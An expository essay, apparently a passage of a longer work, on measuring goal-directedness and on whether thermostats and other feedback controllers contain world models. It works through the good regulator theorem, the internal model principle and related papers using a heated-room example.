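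A low score is hard to interpret. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that a mouse in a grid with no cheese scores 0 whatever it does, so we can't infer from the score whether it is looking for cheese. MacDermott and colleagues describe the score only as evidence about goal-directedness, which depends on the chosen variables. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the "goal" can be about the system's own actions.

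### Random rewards, full effort and short programs

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) measure goal-directedness without choosing a particular goal. They divide the probability that a policy is optimal for a randomly chosen reward by the probability of picking that policy at random. A ratio above 1 suggests goal-directedness.

We can work this out for a room with three temperatures: cold, comfortable and warm. Heating moves the room up a step if it can, and not heating moves it down. There are eight policies, so each has a 1/8 chance of being picked at random. We assume that each temperature gets a random reward and that later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. The policy that always heats is best whenever "warm" has the highest reward, which happens a third of the time, so its ratio is 2.7. "Comfortable" has the highest reward equally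 often, but two thermostat-like policies split those cases, because the best action at the comfortable temperature depends on which neighbor has the higher reward. Each therefore has a ratio of 1.3. A heater that is stuck on again has a higher ratio than a working thermostat, but this measure does give a thermostat wired backwards a ratio of 0.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures confuse goal-directedness with ability. They score a system by

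- (its performance − random performance) / (the best its abilities allow − random performance).

On a day too cold for the heater to bring the example room to 20 °C, the thermostat still scores 1, because nothing it could do would work better. Most of the language models that Everitt and colleagues tested in early 2025 scored less than 1 on at least some tasks. For example, the models measured a block's height fewer times when measuring was one step in building a tower than when it was the whole task. But a fixed thermostat can't perform below its ability, so we learn little from its perfect score.

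An easy task can also make a simple system look more capable than it is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares an agent's moves through a grid with the best possible moves, and finds that accuracy falls as the grid gets larger and more cluttered. The thermostat's ten correct actions out of ten would look impressive beside those results.

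Device descriptions can also accurately predict the behavior of systems that are clearly agents. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write short Python programs to explain what a person or an AI system had done so far, then weighted the programs using Bayes' rule with a small error rate. In two simulated environments, these programs predicted the next actions up to 50% more accurately than rival methods, one of which inferred goals and beliefs. They predicted people's actions about as well as other people did.

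People are still agents when a short program predicts them well, so the success of a device description is weak evidence that a system has no goals. A program can also contain a goal. Some of the behavior that Jha and colleagues tried to predict came from programs that planned routes to find all the green blocks.

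## Whether every good regulator must be a model of what it regulates

Several of the thresholds for agency require a system to have a model of its world. An on-off thermostat doesn't seem to have one, but a well-known theorem from cybernetics appears to prove that it must. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. They thought the theorem meant that anyone designing a regulator had to build a model, and they concluded that the brain must model its environment.

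People still cite the theorem in this way. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) grants that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature "in the relevant sense", and adds that nobody concludes from this that it is conscious. The paper is right that a model wouldn't make a thermostat conscious, but the theorem doesn't show that a thermostat has one. The short proof shows how little "model" means here.

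### Three kinds of weather and three actions

Conant and Ashby call regulation successful if the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. If outcome z has probability p(z), the entropy in bits is

- H(Z) = −sum of p(z) × log₂ p(z).

It is 0 if the outcome is certain, 1 for a fair coin toss, and about 1.58 for three equally likely outcomes.

The theorem involves three variables: the state of the system (S), the regulator's action (R), and the outcome (Z), which S and R together determine. For the example room, let S be the weather, with outdoor temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 °C on equally many days. The regulator can heat at 2 kW, do nothing, or cool at 2 kW. Since the room loses 0.2 kW per degree, 2 kW makes a difference of 10 degrees, and the room settles at these temperatures:

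| Weather | Heat | Off | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold (10 °C) | **20 °C** | 10 °C | 0 °C |
| Mild (20 °C) | 30 °C | **20 °C** | 10 °C |
| Hot (30 °C) | 40 °C | 30 °C | **20 °C** |

A regulator that always does nothing leaves the room at 10, 20 or 30 °C equally often, so the entropy of the room's temperature is 1.58 bits. A regulator that heats on cold days, does nothing on mild days and cools on hot days always brings the room to 20 °C, so the entropy is 0.

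### The proof

The argument is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a regulator achieves the lowest possible entropy but sometimes gets different outcomes in the same weather. For example, it might choose correctly on cold and hot days but toss a coin on mild days between doing nothing and heating. The room is then at 20 °C on five sixths of days and at 30 °C on the rest, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits.
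2. Entropy always falls if we make the likelier of two outcomes even likelier at the expense of the other. The regulator can do this by always doing nothing on mild days, which reduces the entropy to 0.
3. The original regulator therefore didn't have the lowest possible entropy after all. A regulator that does must get only one outcome in each kind of weather.
4. It could still vary its actions if several of them lead to the same outcome, for example by tossing a coin each cold day to choose between two identical heaters. Conant and Ashby count this as unnecessary complexity. If the regulator always uses the same heater, the outcome doesn't change, and each kind of weather now has exactly one action.

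Conant and Ashby's theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator acts as a function of the system's state, or R = h(S). They call such a regulator a model because its actions are the system's states "as seen through a mapping". They concede that an optimal regulator with unnecessary randomness need not be a model, so the "every" in their title is too strong. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point this out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* before proving a different theorem.

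### A model that holds no information

In the weather table, someone who sees the regulator heating can infer that it is cold outside. The regulator's action carries all 1.58 bits of information about the weather, which is at least some reason to call the regulator a model.

If the room is so well insulated that the weather has no effect, and it stays at 20 °C when the regulator does nothing, then the simplest optimal rule is always to do nothing. This rule is a constant function of the weather, so the regulator's action carries no information about the weather. By Conant and Ashby's definition, the regulator would still count as a model of the weather.

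The proof of the good regulator theorem assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state. *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) gives the example of a regulator that just copies this state to its output, which could count as a model however complicated the system is. People building a model usually have to work out a system's variables or structure from limited information, but the proof doesn't require a regulator to do this.

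### A thermostat that holds 350 °F

The theorem's definition of "good" is strange too, because entropy depends on how spread out the outcomes are but not on what they are. Daniel Scholten, who wrote a primer on the theorem, imagines a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350 °F (177 °C). It counts as a good regulator. The example room could have a milder version of this problem. With an extra 4 kW setting, a regulator could heat at 4 kW on cold days and 2 kW on mild days, and do nothing on hot days. The room would always be at 30 °C, and the entropy would be 0, just as it is when the room is always at 20 °C.

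Choosing another measure of success fixes this problem fairly easily. Conant and Ashby mention two, which are whether the outcome belongs to a set of good ones and its average value on a numerical scale, such as the size of an error. They preferred entropy because it also works for outcomes that we can only classify, such as the species of fish in a trawl. If we instead score each outcome by its distance from 20 °C, Scholten's thermostat does badly. The theorem's conclusion still holds, because each kind of weather has a best action and the regulator doesn't need to choose actions at random.

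A better definition of success doesn't help with the insulated room, where the best action is still to do nothing, whatever the weather. The weak definition of a model is therefore a more serious problem than the odd definition of success.

### Kennaway's objection

Alfred Harwood, who has written about the theorem for researchers studying agency, used a thermostat as the standard example of it. His thermostat measures changes in the outdoor temperature and responds to them. The computer scientist Richard Kennaway objected that ordinary room thermostats sense the temperature of the room, which is the outcome, and have no sensor for the weather. The theorem's diagram has an arrow from the system's state to the regulator, but a diagram of an ordinary thermostat would have an arrow from the outcome instead. Kennaway concluded that the theorem doesn't apply to any controller that senses the variable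 it controls.

Conant and Ashby call simple feedback control "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because an error has to occur before the regulator can correct it. If ice-cold air blows past a cow, its brain warms without cooling first, because its skin senses the cold and its body responds before its blood has cooled. They mainly discuss regulators that sense causes in this way, though they say that the theorem covers both kinds.

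They are right that sensing the cause can prevent an error, as the outdoor sensor did in the example room, but the sensor worked only with the right figure for the room's heat loss. Kennaway (2015) points out more generally, in *When causation does not imply correlation*, that a controller that relied only on sensing disturbances would need a detailed model of their effects and couldn't oppose any disturbance it failed to sense. A controller has to sense the variable it controls, but it doesn't have to sense or model anything else.

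Kennaway also simulated a controller with integral action that had to cancel a slowly varying random disturbance. The controller had no sensor for the disturbance, yet its output had a correlation of −0.999 with the disturbance and only 0.002 with the one quantity it did sense. Someone who had only these figures might well conclude that the controller was measuring the disturbance. In Kennaway's household example of the same mistake, a candle next to a thermostat reduces the furnace's output, which might lead an observer to look for a candle sensor.

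The simulation also supports Conant and Ashby a little. The controller's output is almost exactly a function of the disturbance, which is all they require of a model, so a feedback controller can come close to the theorem's conclusion without fitting its diagram. But the controller does this just by adding up its errors, which makes their definition of a model look even weaker.

### Unrolling the loop

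Harwood replied that diagrams of this type can't contain loops, and that he had been thinking of a thermostat over a single time step. To represent feedback, one can "unroll" the loop by joining many copies of the diagram. The temperature at one moment then affects the thermostat's next action, which affects the temperature a moment later.

Kennaway objected that time is continuous, so a room thermostat has no natural time step, and in more complicated systems the causal relationships one finds may depend on the step one chooses. He thought differential equations were the right tool. He added that an unrolled diagram can have any number of copies, so one can reason about it only by using the fact that they repeat, which in his view reintroduces the loop.

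Using steps instead of continuous time makes little difference for the example room. When it is 0 °C outside, the room cools by only about 0.07 degrees a minute, so a thermostat that took a reading once a minute would behave almost exactly like one that sensed the temperature continuously. But unrolling doesn't answer Kennaway's original objection, because the unrolled diagram still has no arrow from the weather to the thermostat.

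One could make the thermostat fit the theorem by choosing the variables differently. Harwood suggests, in the discussion below his *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025), that S could be the system's state at the start of a step and Z its state at the end. The theorem then implies only that the simplest optimal thermostat's action is a function of the room's current state. Wentworth likewise describes the theorem's content as trivial for feedback control. The on-off thermostat doesn't quite satisfy even this version, because at 20 °C its heater may be on or off. Its action is a function of the state only if the state includes whether the heater is already running.

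An on-off thermostat isn't an optimal regulator. Its normal cycle spreads the temperature almost evenly between 19 and 21 °C, which gives an entropy of about 4.3 bits if we divide the range into tenths of a degree. In steady weather at 0 °C, a heater running constantly at 4 kW would hold the room at 20 °C, with an entropy of 0. The good regulator theorem applies only to regulators that achieve the lowest possible entropy, so it doesn't apply to a thermostat that lets the temperature swing by 2 degrees.

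Kennaway is right about thermostats, which can regulate a room well without sensing or modeling the weather. Harwood is right that one can represent a feedback loop without a cycle, and his interest in the theorem doesn't depend on thermostats. When Kennaway asked for a practical example, Harwood called it "a toy model". Harwood cares about entropy because reducing it is often part of achieving a goal. A thermostat could achieve an average of 25 °C by making every temperature from −25 to 75 °C equally likely, but a better one would keep the room close to 25 °C. Kennaway replied that a worse thermostat could keep the room just as close to 40 °C.

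### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth asked when a regulator must actually construct a model, rather than just behave as if it had one. In his version, the regulator first receives evidence, X, about the state of the system and stores a summary, M. Later it receives Y, which determines its task, and it chooses an action using only M and Y.

Wentworth gives four conditions under which the summary must be a model:

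- The regulator makes the best possible decisions with the information it has.
- It has to keep some of the early information until it acts.
- Storage is costly, so it keeps as little as it can.
- The possible tasks are varied enough that, for any two different probability distributions over the system's state, at least one task calls for different actions.

Under these conditions, the summary is equivalent to the probability distribution over the system's state given the evidence, in the sense that two pieces of evidence lead to the same summary if and only if they imply the same distribution.

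For example, suppose a heating controller receives evidence in the evening about whether the next day will be cold or mild, and is then given one of two decisions to make before dawn, without knowing in the evening which it will be. One is whether to preheat the house, which saves $1 if the day is cold and wastes $1 if it is mild, so it is worth doing if the chance of cold is above 50%. The other is whether to order extra fuel, which costs $3 either way and saves $4 if the day is cold, so it is worth doing if the chance is above 75%.

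| Evidence | Chance of cold | Preheat? | Order fuel? | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady barometer | 20% | no | no | A |
| Falling barometer | 60% | yes | no | B |
| Forecast of frost | 60% | yes | no | B |
| Falling barometer and forecast of frost | 90% | yes | yes | C |

If the controller only had to decide whether to preheat, it could store a single yes or no, and 60% and 90% would share a summary. Because it might have to decide about fuel instead, it needs to keep them apart. It doesn't need to store whether a 60% chance came from the barometer or the forecast, because the best actions are the same either way. Similarly, in the general proof, different distributions need different summaries because some task would otherwise go wrong, while observations that lead to the same distribution share a summary because storing the difference would waste memory.

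A reader objected in the comments that the summary alone doesn't contain the distribution. In this example, nothing about the letter B means "60%". We can learn what B stands for only from how the controller uses it, and two tasks would narrow the chance of cold only to between 50 and 75%. The reader concluded that the regulator as a whole encodes the distribution, which seems right.

Another reader applied the result to neural networks, which compress their training data into weights and later use those weights on new inputs. Wentworth agreed with the general idea but said that applying it would require carefully matching the parts of each network to the diagram.

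This demand doesn't apply to an on-off thermostat. It has one fixed task and takes a reading at the moment it acts, so it doesn't need to store any evidence about the weather. Its one bit of memory records whether the heater is running. Turning the dial gives it a different task, but the thermostat can still just compare the current temperature with the new limits. Wentworth's conditions better fit a planner that has to estimate the heat stored in the walls from past readings and doesn't yet know tomorrow's electricity prices.

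### Later versions of the theorem

Wentworth also proved a simpler result for regulators maximizing expected utility with imperfect information. The best simple regulator acts as if it worked out the probability distribution over the system's state and chose its action from that alone. He wasn't sure whether this also held for minimizing entropy, because the best action in one situation can then depend on what the regulator does in others. For example, if a room is always at 20 °C on cold days and 30 °C on hot days, its temperature has zero entropy on each kind of day, but 1 bit overall if the two kinds are equally common.

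Harwood showed in 2025 that the result does hold for entropy, even if the outcome is partly random. Suppose that, given the same evidence, a regulator takes one action with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. Let A be the overall distribution of outcomes if it always took the first action in that situation, and B the distribution if it always took the second. The actual distribution is the mixture qA + (1 − q)B. The entropy of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the entropies of its parts:

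- H(qA + (1 − q)B) ≥ qH(A) + (1 − q)H(B).

At least one of A and B therefore has an entropy no higher than the mixture's, so the regulator loses nothing by always taking the corresponding action. If A and B differ, doing so is strictly better. The same reasoning shows that the regulator needn't distinguish between pieces of evidence that imply the same distribution over the system's state.

Harwood stresses that this result concerns what a regulator does, not how it works inside. An optimal regulator behaves as if it calculates probabilities, but it could equally be a stored table. The function can still be constant, as it is in the insulated room.

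*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) uses a broader definition, under which a regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator shortens the shortest possible description of the world. Ruffini argues that a regulator probably contains such a model if it makes the record of what it regulates much easier to compress. By this definition, an on-off thermostat has "a very compressed model", which includes the fact that heating raises the temperature. But the thermostat lacks the kind of model required by the internal model principle, a stricter result in control theory about perfect regulation.

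Knowing the thermostat can't shorten the description of the example room by much, because the same thermostat would work in many other rooms. The evidence for even this small model also depends on the weather. If the outside temperature stays at 0 °C, an unheated room cools to 0 °C and stays there, and its temperature record is easier to compress than the regular cycle the thermostat produces. The thermostat makes the record simpler only when the weather varies enough to make an unheated room's temperature hard to describe.

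## What a controller's internal state can be said to represent

With integral action, the controller's running total ends up matching the heat the room loses (4 kW when it is 0 °C outside and 5 kW when it is −5 °C), although the controller has no outdoor sensor. The total might therefore be said to represent the heat loss. Conant and Ashby's definition of a model is too weak to test this claim, since a rule of always doing nothing can satisfy it. Researchers have since proposed several other definitions, and an on-off thermostat has a model under some of them but not others.

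### The internal model principle

In the mid-1970s, the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved that a controller for a linear system must contain a part that behaves like the source of the disturbances if it is to cancel a class of disturbances exactly and keep doing so when the controlled system changes. This result is called the internal model principle. *Symmetry invariance for adapting biological systems* (2010) defines this part as one that the error drives and that can produce every signal in the class by itself when the error is zero.

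For steady weather, the running total is such a part. In steady weather, the outdoor temperature is constant (dT_out/dt = 0). The total changes at a rate equal to the error e, so it is also constant when the error is zero. Sontag, in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, suggests thinking of the internal model's output as a "best guess" of the outside signal, based on how far the controlled quantity is from its target.

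In the example room, the controller's total is a guess about how much heat the room is losing, not about the weather. It settles at 5 when it is −5 °C outside, and also when it is 0 °C outside and the leaky window raises the heat loss to 0.25 kW per degree, so someone who could read only the total couldn't tell which had happened.

The running total is not enough to hold the room at exactly 20 °C if the weather keeps changing. Suppose the outdoor temperature swings smoothly between −5 and 5 °C every 24 hours. The heater's power would have to swing between 3 and 5 kW, but the total stops changing whenever the error is zero. So with this controller, the room keeps swinging by about 0.24 °C on either side of the setpoint.

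An oscillator with the same period removes the swing. It consists of two stored numbers, p and q, which follow

- dp/dt = 0.262q + e
- dq/dt = −0.262p.

The figure 0.262 is 2π/24. The controller adds p to the heater's power. When the error is zero, p rises and falls every 24 hours by itself. Any error adjusts the size and timing of the swing until p cancels the effect of the weather, and the room then stays at 20 °C.

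The cancellation is exact only if the oscillator's period matches the disturbance's. With a 25-hour oscillator, the room would still swing by about 0.02 degrees, which no occupant would notice. *Event disturbance rejection* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a small timing mismatch between the internal model and the disturbance leaves a steady error.

The controller needs some kind of internal clock. If the room is always at exactly 20 °C, the thermometer reads the same at noon and at midnight, so the controller can't use the reading to determine when to change the power. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) gives a short proof of this idea for systems that move in steps between a finite number of states. As long as regulation is perfect, the controller's next state depends only on its present one. If the controller's state also reflects what the outside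 world is doing, the controller must go through a faithful copy of the outside world's sequence of states.

### What the principle assumes

The argument about the clock assumes that the controller measures only the error. With an outdoor sensor, the feedforward controller could also cancel the daily swing, without a total or an oscillator. But it needs the right figure for heat loss, as the example of the bad window showed. Wonham's stronger claim, which covers this case, is that the controller needs both error feedback and an internal model if perfect regulation has to continue despite such changes in the plant.

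Sontag points out that some further condition is always necessary, because a system whose output is zero whatever the input, such as a perfectly insulated room, adapts perfectly but contains no model of anything. Sontag's own version of the principle replaces the requirement that regulation survive changes in the plant with a requirement that sudden changes in the disturbance show up in the output. To meet this requirement, a room would have to cool at least briefly during a cold snap.

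Sontag had biology in mind, where brief responses to a change are often useful. When the concentration of a chemical around the bacterium *E. coli* changes to a new steady level, its receptor activity changes and then returns to normal. In the equations Sontag analyzes, the total concentration of receptors, bound and unbound, acts as the running total of the error. Sontag also suggests that circadian clocks might be internal models of day and night.

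An on-off thermostat has no running total and no oscillator that matches the weather. Its one bit of memory keeps flipping even when the weather is steady. The heater's average output, 4 kW or 5 kW, depends on how long it stays on, but no part of the thermostat settles at either value. This doesn't contradict the principle, which concerns perfect regulation, because the thermostat lets the room temperature swing by 2 degrees. Wonham mentions on-off control only as a possible extension of the result, and calls the principle a crude account of a "primitive" intelligence that leaves learning out.

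### A model as a simplified copy

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, ask whether control theorists and cognitive scientists mean the same thing by "model". They start with a general definition. A system M models a system X if we can assign every state of X to a state of M, leaving no state of M unused, so that the two stay in step. For systems without inputs, this means that

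- μ(next state of x) = next state of μ(x),

where μ(x) is the state of M that we assign to the state x.

A 12-hour clock models a 24-hour day in this sense. We assign both 3:00 and 15:00 to the clock's "3", so we can read the hour from the clock but not whether it is morning or afternoon. Letting an hour pass and then reading the clock gives the same answer as reading the clock and then moving its hand forward an hour.

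Baltieri and colleagues then examine the assumptions behind Wonham's work, including that the controller ignores the plant once the system is on target. They call this assumption quite strong, because a controller that allows a margin of error has to keep reacting to noise to stay within that margin. An on-off thermostat violates the assumption even without noise, because it has to respond to the temperature at both ends of its target range, such as 19 and 21 °C.

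They have more trouble with the assumption that each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole system once regulation has succeeded. They find this "hard to motivate in practice". If the controller in the example room has two running totals, each adding up the same error and contributing its own share of the heat, the totals must sum to 4 when it is 0 °C outside. But they could be 1 and 3 or 2 and 2, depending on where they started. The controller still holds the room at 20 °C just as well, but the weather no longer determines its state.

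Without this assumption, Baltieri and colleagues can still prove that the controller is a model, but of the whole system of weather, room and controller rather than of the weather alone. They also allow for trivial models, in which the part doing the modeling has no connection to the rest. By their definition, a metronome in the corner of a room is a trivial model of the system of metronome and room.

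Baltieri and colleagues' main result connects such models with Bayesian filtering, a standard method for updating beliefs about something hidden and changing, such as an aircraft's position, as observations come in. If we read the assignment backwards, each state of M stands for all the states of X assigned to it. The clock's "3" becomes the belief that it is either 3:00 or 15:00, and an hour later its "4" becomes the belief that it is either 4:00 or 16:00. These beliefs list possibilities without giving them probabilities. Baltieri and colleagues prove that the beliefs always update consistently.

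A clock performs a very simple kind of filtering, in which observations make no difference. It moves from "3" to "4" whatever the light outside. Similarly, when an integral controller has reached its target, the belief attributed to it stays the same until an error appears. A thermostat responds to its reading all the time, so to interpret it we need a definition that lets observations make a difference.

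### Every good regulator can be interpreted as having beliefs

In the "good regulator theorem" of Virgo and colleagues, an observer first chooses a good set, which contains the situations that count as success. The device is a good regulator if there is at least one collection of good situations that the device and its environment never leave once they are in it. The theorem is that we can then interpret the device as having beliefs about its environment that update consistently and always imply that its goal is met.

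A simplified thermostat shows how this works. Suppose that the room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The switch turns the heater on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C, and the good set is 19 to 21 °C. The system goes around a cycle of four situations:

- on at 19 → on at 20 → off at 21 → off at 20 → on at 19.

We find what a state of the switch "believes" by listing the temperatures that occur with it. "On" means that the temperature is 19 or 20 degrees, and "off" means that it is 20 or 21.

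We can now check the updates. A perfect reasoner who believed "19 or 20" and heated for one step would expect 20 or 21, and the next reading would show which:

| Belief before | Reading after one step | Exact conclusion | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| on: 19 or 20 | 20 | 20 | on: 19 or 20 |
| on: 19 or 20 | 21 | 21 | off: 20 or 21 |
| off: 20 or 21 | 20 | 20 | off: 20 or 21 |
| off: 20 or 21 | 19 | 19 | on: 19 or 20 |

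The belief after each step includes the exact conclusion, so it is never false, but it is vaguer than it needs to be. A reading of 20 shows that the temperature is exactly 20, and the switch can't store that detail because it has only two states. Virgo and colleagues allow a reasoner to forget in this way, and without that allowance the thermostat would fail the test.

The general proof is the same check in abstract form. If every situation in the collection leads to another in the collection, the belief attached to the next state must include what actually happens. Conversely, beliefs that update consistently always correspond to such a collection.

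These beliefs are odd by everyday standards. McCarthy's thermostat turns on the heat because it believes the room is too cold, but this one never believes anything is wrong.

### The doorstop and the choices an observer makes

Virgo and colleagues accept that such a model may be trivial, and give the example of a doorstop. It has one state, no sensor and no moving parts, but it keeps a door open, so it is a good regulator and the theorem applies. It can be interpreted as having a single, unchanging belief that the door is in an acceptable position and will still be in one a moment later. They see little reason to take this interpretation seriously, and contrast the doorstop with a detective who eliminates suspects as clues come in, whose beliefs would depend closely on the evidence.

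The thermostat is only a slightly better example of representation than the doorstop, since it has two beliefs and its reading determines when it switches between them. Virgo and colleagues think what matters is how closely a system is intertwined with its environment, but they leave measuring this to later work.

Precise beliefs don't show that a controller is closely connected to the room either. A timer that heats for two steps and then stops for two will follow the same cycle as the thermostat if it starts when the simplified room is at 19 °C. Each of the timer's four states occurs at only one temperature, so this method always assigns it a belief about the exact temperature, while the belief it assigns the thermostat always leaves two temperatures possible. Yet the timer has no thermometer, and if it started a step late, it would let the room get too cold.

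The observer also has a lot of freedom. Suppose we count anything from 18 to 22 °C as good. The same thermostat stays in this wider range from more starting points, and we can take "on" to mean "18, 19, 20 or 21". Or we could connect the thermostat to a water tank, as in Dennett's example, and take "on" to mean "19 or 20 cm". Virgo and colleagues say that an observer has to choose the system's boundary, its goal and how it pursues that goal, and that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the device.

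The choice isn't arbitrary, though. If an electrician wires the simplified thermostat backwards, the room leaves the range from 19 to 21 °C within a few steps, whatever its starting temperature, so no interpretation of this kind is available for that goal. The theorem is good evidence that describing a working thermostat in terms of beliefs picks out a real pattern, but poor evidence that the thermostat contains information about the room. We had to know how the room behaves to work out the beliefs.

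### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that anyone who can observe how a sufficiently capable agent responds to different goals can work out how its environment behaves. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another state.

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose that half an hour of heating brings a room from 19 to 20 °C with probability 0.7, because the occupants sometimes leave a door open. The agent must make 100 attempts, and it succeeds if it meets either of two goals:

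- The room reaches 20 °C at most r times.
- The room reaches 20 °C more than r times.

The agent must choose between "more than r" and "at most r", and its actions show which it has chosen. The better choice is "more than 50" when r is 50 and "at most 90" when r is 90. The best possible agent switches at r = 70, so an observer who tries every value of r can infer from its choices alone that the probability is about 0.7, without looking inside the agent or watching the room.

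Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for a failure rate δ. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps that the agent must complete in order. If the agent meets this standard for all goals up to depth n, the error in the recovered probability is at most

- √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

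With P = 0.7 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.20 at depth 11 and 0.06 at depth 101. If the agent is half as likely to succeed as the best possible one, the limit at depth 101 rises to 0.09. Even an agent that fails often must therefore encode an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents trained on more experience could handle deeper goals, and the average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal depth. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem's guarantee didn't strictly apply.

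The result does not hold for agents that have to deal only with goals for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer cannot narrow down the probabilities at all from such an agent's choices, even if it chooses perfectly. To warm the room in the next half hour, the agent only needs to know that heating is the best action, and heating is best whether it works 70% or 90% of the time.

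### Why one setpoint is not enough

The goal "eventually reach 20 °C" has depth one, even for a thermostat that runs all winter, and the bound gives no information at that depth. Turning the dial shifts the thermostat's two switching limits, which gives it another goal of the same kind. We can't set it to choose between one sequence of temperatures and another.

Nobody could find a room's heat loss by studying the thermostat's policy, because the same policy works in rooms with different heat losses. "On at 19, off at 21" works in the example room with a heat loss of 0.2 kW per degree, and it works unchanged with the bad window.

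With explicit MPC, by contrast, an engineer who knew the general form of the room's equation could use a detailed version of the stored table to work out how fast the room loses heat and how warm the heater can make it. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because the table serves only one goal, but the designer's model shaped the entries. The controller makes no predictions while it runs, so a policy can encode a model that the controller never uses.

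Richens and colleagues make the same distinction. They prove that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it or knows anything in a deeper sense. Their proof also assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment, which a real heating controller can't. The earlier proof that robust agents learn causal models dealt with changes to the environment instead of changes of goal. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge. An agent can pursue any goal in an unchanging world without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other.

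### The Watt governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that a simple feedback device can work without representing anything. His example was the governor that James Watt fitted to the steam engine. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms that carry metal balls. When the engine runs too fast, the arms swing outwards and, through a linkage, partly close the steam valve. Van Gelder contrasted this with an imaginary computer that measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction and then adjusts the valve. He thought minds might be more like the governor than the computer.

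It is natural to say that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. Van Gelder gave four reasons for not saying so, and Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, answers each of them:

- **Standard explanations of the governor never mention representations.** Bechtel replies that they rely on the idea without using the word. Watt added the arms because the valve couldn't respond to the flywheel's speed directly, and the arms put the speed into a form that the valve could use.
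- **A correlation between angle and speed isn't enough for representation.** Bechtel agrees, but adds that something also uses the correlation, namely the valve.
- **The correlation isn't even exact, because the arms lag behind the speed.** On Bechtel's account, a representation can be out of date or wrong and still be a representation.
- **Angle and speed continuously determine each other, which is too subtle a relationship for the idea of representation.** Bechtel sees no reason why something can't stand in for a quantity that it also helps to change.

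Bechtel's account applies easily to a thermostat. The bend of the metal strip stands in for the room's temperature, and the switch uses it. If a lamp warms the strip, the strip misrepresents the room's temperature, and the switch responds to the wrong value.

Bechtel is more convincing than van Gelder on whether the governor's arms stand in for the engine's speed, but he calls this a very low-level representation, and we can conclude little about minds from it. Van Gelder could still reply that the governor's equations are enough to predict everything it does, without the word "representation". People object to ascribing beliefs to thermostats on much the same grounds.

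Even if the arms represent the actual speed, nothing in the governor represents the desired speed. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, points out that the governor is a proportional controller, so the engine settles at a slightly lower speed when its load increases. The example room, which also has a proportional controller, likewise settles at a lower temperature when the weather gets colder. The controller's law, u = 2(20 − T), is identical to u = 2(22 − T) − 4, so we could equally say that it aims at 22 °C and subtracts a constant. Neither the law nor the room's behavior identifies 20 °C as the target.

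Integral action removes this ambiguity, because the running total stops changing only when the room is at 20 °C. Weinberger concludes that such a controller has to keep track of its setpoint internally, in a way that a proportional one doesn't. On this view, whether a controller has a target of its own to represent depends on how it is built, not just on how we describe it.

### Which controllers have a model

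The table applies these senses of "model" to four controllers and adds the ordinary engineering sense, an equation a controller uses to predict the results of its actions. None of the four meets Richens and colleagues' condition, because each has only one kind of goal.

| Sense of "model" | On-off thermostat | Proportional and integral | MPC with a fixed model | Open-loop timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
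| A part stands in for the room's temperature (Bechtel) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| An observer can ascribe consistent beliefs (Virgo and colleagues) | yes | yes | yes | only if nothing disturbs the room |
| A part reproduces the disturbance by itself (Wonham) | no | for steady weather | no | no |
| An equation predicts the results of actions | no | no | yes | no |
| Competence at many goals guarantees a recoverable world model (Richens and colleagues) | no | no | no | no |
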